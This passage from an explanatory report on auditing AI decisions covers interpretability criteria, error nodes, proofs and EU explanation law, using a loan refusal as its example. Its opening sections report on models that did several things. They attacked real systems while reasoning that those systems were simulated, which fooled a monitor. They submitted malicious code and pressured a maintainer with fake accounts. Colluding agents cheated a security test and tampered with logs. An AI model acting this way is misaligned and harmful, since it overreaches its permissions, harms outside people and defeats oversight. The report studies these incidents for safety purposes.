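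### A monitor that believed the reasoning

Anthropic also ran its offline monitor, a language model that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the three transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of them.

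Hiding the reasoning doesn't always work, though. In the research model's transcript, the monitor flagged nothing in the messages, actions or results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An auditor may do better to judge the actions once without the stated reasons and once with them, then look into any difference between the two judgments.

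### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 attacked at a certain point, and also why training produced a model that would. It found no single root cause for the second. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 3% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic checked, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which in those cases was true.

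The best lead is a set of training tasks meant to teach models to respect limits, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. In a later experiment, the researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that including them would have prevented this attack.

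### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In a separate incident that July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's researchers were more careful than Anthropic had been in July, saying they weren't yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

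Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's later investigation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary that Mythos 5 would have worked from after a compaction and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But with all 16 statements added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

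This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear notice stopped the original route. The position of the text may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its notice in the latest tool output, while AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also lost much of their effect after a few turns. But the tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

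AISI's reruns also didn't start from exactly the same situation as the incident. The model's original summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced them with neutral wording in all their experiments. This makes it more striking that the attacks persisted, but leaves unclear how much the misleading summary contributed to the original attack.

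The team lists 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common one in Mythos 5's answers, at 90%, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, and the team takes this as a sign of motivated reasoning. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion. The team acknowledges that much of its evidence is the models' own reasoning and answers, which it doesn't know how to verify.

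Six of the seven models in the team's main comparison, including two from OpenAI, showed similar gaps between their answers and actions. The team left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In 89% of runs on a separate set of simulated security tasks, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. This was correct, but Mythos 5 had written much the same about the real internet, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is in one.

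### OpenAI's agents and outside investigators

Anthropic and AISI were each investigating incidents in tests they had run or commissioned. Both have arranged for reviews by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its agreement with Anthropic has an initial term of eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. It covers the four incidents in the September assessment, including one the company found in August.

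METR had already helped to investigate an OpenAI incident from the same month, in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident, but the investigators say it redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

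The scale of this incident also makes a single action harder to audit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent may have attacked because of something another agent posted hours earlier. A trace of the attacking agent could show that the post influenced it, but an investigator would have to audit the other agent to find out why it wrote the post.

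## How complete an explanation an auditor would need

None of these methods explains everything that happened inside a model. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim about the refused loan. Some claims need only one well-tested path, and others need no tracing. But to report that the model had no hidden motive, she has to rule out every other influence that could have changed the answer.

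### What different claims require

| Claim about the refusal | Evidence that could support it | How much of the computation the auditor must explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model represented the applicant's ethnicity | A readout of its activations that is known to be accurate | None |
| Ethnicity contributed to "deny" | A path from that representation to the output, confirmed by an intervention | That path |
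| The model would have approved the loan without it | Reruns with ethnicity removed and everything else unchanged | None, if the edit is clean |
| Nothing else mattered | An account of every other influence large enough to change the answer | Nearly all of it |

An auditor has to test separately whether a factor contributed to a decision and whether the decision would have been different without it. If a low income and a large debt are each enough for a refusal, both can contribute even though removing either one would not change the decision. A factor that contributes little can still change the decision, as the hidden objective may have done when the model put chocolate in the soup.

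Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can estimate the feature better with the model's activations than without them. At the highest, an account of the features correctly predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to build it. A substitute that preserves the model's behavior reaches only an intermediate level. Even an account at the highest level wouldn't rule out that something else mattered, unless its predictions covered every change that could matter.

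The auditor's task is easier if she names the factor she wants to rule out. If she changes the name, address and birthplace in the file in many combinations and the gap between "deny" and "approve" hardly moves, she has good evidence, without needing a trace, that ethnicity inferred from those details didn't decide the case. But the test can't rule out a factor she hasn't thought of, such as a secret list of employers.

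### Formal criteria for a circuit

A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behavior by itself, and necessary if the behavior disappears without it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used three more precise criteria to evaluate a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

The circuit identifies who receives something in a sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads copy the right name to the output, and others suppress the wrong one.

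Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when only the listed parts work normally and researchers replace the others with average activations. M \ K means the model without the parts in K. The criteria are:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C

minimality: for every part v in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K and v)) − F(C \ K)| is large

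Faithfulness measures whether a circuit alone is enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Completeness is much more demanding, because the circuit must still behave like the whole model when researchers remove any combination of the circuit's parts from both. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to make a difference in at least one of these tests.

The completeness test can detect the missing debt feature in the earlier loan example, where either a low income or a high debt fully activates a "reject" feature and creates a gap of 3. The circuit "income → reject → deny" is both sufficient and necessary, although it leaves out the debt. If K is the income feature, removing K from the circuit lowers the gap to 0, but removing it from the whole model leaves the gap at 3 because of the debt, so the circuit is incomplete. The auditor can fix this by adding the debt feature. Income still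 belongs in the larger circuit, because once debt is removed, removing income lowers the gap from 3 to 0.

Running this test in full takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers have to try a sample or search for the sets most likely to reveal a problem. Wang and colleagues found that the criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. Their F is also an average over many prompts, so a good value doesn't explain why the model gets a particular sentence wrong, as GPT-2 small does for about one in five of these sentences.

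*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that "minimal" can mean several things when applied to a circuit. Its example network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts using exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Part 1 computes x₂, parts 2 and 3 each compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and part 6 always gives 0, so the network's output always equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if its output matches the network's on every input.

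| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

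Small circuits are easier to read, but an auditor should be wary of an algorithm that looks for the smallest one. In the loan example, the circuit with both income and debt isn't locally minimal, because removing income alone leaves the output unchanged. The algorithm would drop one of the two, so the applicant would never learn one of the reasons for her refusal. A circuit that met the criteria of Wang and colleagues would include both.

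### Whether the unexplained part could reverse the decision

Completeness doesn't have to be perfect. What matters is whether the part the auditor can't explain was large enough to change the answer. As an illustration with invented numbers, take two refused applicants and add up everything that feeds directly into the gap between the logits of "deny" and "approve":

| Contribution to the gap | Applicant A | Applicant B |
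|---|---|---|
| Features that favor "deny" | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Features that favor "approve" | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Error nodes | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total gap | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Gap without the error nodes | +1.4 | −0.2 |

If we ignore the signs, the unexplained share is the same for both applicants:

A: 0.4 / (2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 13%

B: 0.4 / (1.2 + 1.4 + 0.4) ≈ 13%

Without the error nodes, the model would still refuse A but would approve B. The features in B's graph add up to an approval, so the auditor can't explain B's refusal without knowing what the error nodes represent. An average score over many graphs would not show this difference.

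The refusal of A could still depend on A's ethnicity, because the error nodes' total of −0.4 is a net figure. It might combine +1.5 from A's ethnicity with −1.9 from something else. Without the ethnicity effect, the gap would be 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model would approve the loan. To rule this out, the auditor would have to show that no single unexplained influence pushed the gap towards "deny" by as much as 1.0. The graph gives the size of each error node separately, which helps, but opposite influences can also cancel inside one node.

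She also has to look further back than the last step. In the toy graph from earlier, "likely to default" received a fifth of its input from an error node, so part of its contribution to the output was unexplained too. If we treat that graph's output as the gap and trace it back to its starting points, we get

1.68 (postcode) + 0.42 (error at "likely to default") + 0.90 (error at the output) = 3.0

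Only 56% of the influence starts at the postcode, a fairly poor score, but the gap would still be 1.68 without either error, as long as "likely to default" stayed above its threshold. So removing a large unexplained part can leave a decision unchanged if the explained part is strong enough, though even a small unexplained part can reverse a close decision. These subtractions assume that the rest of the computation stays the same, so the auditor would still need to check important results in the original model.

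If the bank's model picks between only two possible answers at random, according to their probabilities, removing the error nodes would lower B's chance of refusal from 55% to 45% and raise A's from 73% to 80%. The auditor could say that the unexplained part made B's refusal more likely, but not that B would otherwise have received the loan.

### Decisions spread over thousands of tokens

All of this applies to one token. If the bank's model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before "deny", the auditor needs a graph for each of those tokens as well.

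At the rates Patel and colleagues report, annotating 2,000 graphs by hand would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or one to two years of full-time work. Using a language model would cost $100 to $1,200. For the 50,000 tokens in which Anthropic's research model reasoned about whether its internet was real, annotation would take 25 to 50 years by hand or cost $2,500 to $30,000 with a language model.

A bank could afford the automatic version for an important case, but these figures come from short prompts and a small model. A loan file of 3,000 tokens would have about 700,000 active features before pruning if it had as many per token as in the CLT for Haiku. Someone would also have to combine thousands of graphs into one explanation.

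The auditor could save a lot of work by using resampling to find where a refusal becomes much more likely, then tracing only the tokens there. This is a sensible way to show that a particular factor mattered, but it is less useful for showing that nothing else did, because a hidden factor could have influenced the decision at any token she skipped.

Even if she traced every token, small risks would add up. Suppose each graph has a one in 1,000 chance of missing an influence that changed the course of the reasoning, and that these chances are independent. Over 2,000 tokens, the chance of missing at least one is

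1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

To keep the total risk below 5%, she would need graphs that miss such an influence less than once in about 39,000 tokens.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers a full mechanistic understanding of long agent runs "far beyond current capabilities". It describes research on particular mechanisms, such as the circuits involved in following harmful instructions, as more promising. It expects companies to comply with rules on explanations by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes instead of presenting its chain of thought. A bank can keep such records for every loan. They would show what information the model received and what it did, but not how it used that information.

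### Attempts to prove an explanation

Testing an explanation on a sample of inputs can't guarantee that it holds for the rest. Researchers have looked for stronger tests and, in some cases, mathematical proofs.

Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Researchers state exactly what information each part of a model is supposed to carry, then replace the part's activations with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If "poor district" carries only the district's poverty, replacing its activation with one from the file of an applicant in another poor district shouldn't matter. A large drop in performance shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Good performance doesn't prove the explanation right, because errors can cancel and researchers can sample only some replacements. Redwood's first examples were a small transformer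 that checks whether brackets balance and a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to prove minimum accuracies for tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once. But the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, and these small unexplained errors compound. Attribution graphs, which come from models many thousands of times larger, have a similar problem with error nodes.

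Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs. If f_G is the whole network and f_C is the circuit with everything else held constant, the requirement is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of a given input

One method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. Verification software, which can bound a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, then checks that the outputs of the two never differ by more than δ in that region. A similar construction checks that the circuit still works when the removed parts take any values the network could produce within the region. In experiments, tiny changes to the input were enough to break circuits that earlier methods had chosen by testing samples.

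The auditor needs this type of guarantee for a close decision. If each of the circuit's logits is within δ of the model's, the gap between them is within 2δ of the model's gap. For applicant A, whose gap is 1.0, a circuit with δ below 0.5 would have to give the same answer as the model. For applicant B, δ would have to be below 0.1.

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image models, where a slightly altered picture is still a picture. Changing the postcode in a loan file alters the model's input more sharply, because the new tokens have quite different vectors, so the guarantee may not cover the altered file. The number of checks needed to find a locally minimal circuit can also grow with the square of the number of parts, up to about 100 million for a model with 10,000 parts. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit would take only about 14 checks, but that circuit may contain many parts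 that do nothing.

A proof that a circuit agrees with the model also doesn't identify the model's reasons, since more than one circuit can match the model's output on every input, as in the network with six parts.

### Partial evidence in a risk report

Skeptics conclude from these limits that interpretability can't reliably rule out deception. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the problem of credibly claiming that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is "largely unsolved", even when anyone can download the model's weights.

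Anthropic largely accepts this but still uses interpretability. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 very probably has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", or harmful aims pursued consistently across many situations. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the model's internal states well enough to decide this by studying the model alone. It compares the problem to detecting deception in people, where neuroscience can't give a definite answer either.

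The argument therefore combines several types of evidence. Anthropic had seen no sign of such goals in earlier, similar models, and it saw little in the training process that would reward them. It also found no evidence of them when it tested Opus 4.6. The model seemed too unreliable to hide such goals for long. When asked to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job, it succeeded 18% of the time when its reasoning was monitored and 16% when it wrote no reasoning. Anthropic doesn't consider any of its main claims sufficient by itself.

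Interpretability researchers contributed several person-weeks of open-ended investigation. Anthropic thinks this work would likely, though not certainly, have caught a harmful goal that was active in many contexts, but doesn't think it would likely have caught one active only in contexts the researchers didn't study. Anthropic also used interpretability to strengthen its behavioral tests, running most of the important ones both normally and with steering vectors meant to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

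A simple calculation shows why weak evidence can be worth having. Earlier, a clean trace that would catch a hidden consideration a quarter of the time lowered the auditor's estimate from 20% to about 16%. Suppose she adds two other checks that would each catch it half the time, and both find nothing. If the checks fail independently and never raise false alarms, the chance that a hidden consideration remains is

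0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 4.5%

But if the other two checks would also miss the considerations that one of the better checks misses, they add nothing and the chance is about 11%. So the strength of a combined argument depends on whether its parts fail for different reasons. A model that recognizes tests could defeat many behavioral checks at once, and interpretability is valuable partly because it might still work on such a model.

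Anthropic had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, but it made the narrower claim that if a subject didn't appear in Opus 4.6's reasoning, the model probably wasn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. Its evidence was that replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt the model's performance on math problems, so the model wasn't relying on a hidden code in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can do much more than their predecessors without writing anything down, so the same claim would rule out less unwritten thinking in these models.

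The break-ins in July 2026 involved other models, so they don't refute the conclusion about Opus 4.6. But they do show that the risk Anthropic was least able to exclude was real. In its later investigation, Anthropic described recklessness and biased reasoning that appeared in particular situations. This is closer to the context-dependent misbehavior it thought interpretability would probably miss than to a hidden goal pursued everywhere.

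This combined approach is better suited to approving a whole model than to explaining one refusal.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

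Article 86 requires far less than an account of everything that mattered. A bank might meet the requirement by explaining that the model recommended a refusal, that an employee confirmed it, and that the main reasons were the applicant's debts and income. For applicant B, though, the identified reasons add up to an approval, so a list of main elements wouldn't explain the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

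It is unclear whether the applicant can use this right yet. The Act's general application date was August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). But in July the EU postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, until December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It didn't postpone Article 86, so on paper the right already applies, even though the rules that determine which systems it covers don't apply yet.

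Another provision may keep existing systems out for longer. In the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect are covered by the Act only if their design changes significantly from that date. Public authorities and prohibited uses have separate arrangements. Read literally, the provision would exclude a private bank's current model from Article 86 unless the bank significantly redesigned it after December 2027.

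The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and may help the applicant more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the law's provisions on automated decisions. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law allows a significant decision to be fully automated, they can also ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

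In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the first of these rights in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, and suggested that a company might instead explain to what extent changes in the personal data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by editing the file and rerunning the model. A full attribution graph would probably fail the court's test even if it were perfect.

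Interpretability could still help a bank find the correct reasons to give for a decision. Sharkey and colleagues thought it could make the reasons for a model's outputs easier to obtain, though they were unsure how technical progress would lead to better governance.

Under discrimination law, the harder question is whether ethnicity influenced the refusal at all. To investigate this across many applicants, the bank may need data on their ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The amended AI Act allows organizations to process such data, subject to safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect bias likely to lead to illegal discrimination. But the provision doesn't oblige a bank to look for such bias.
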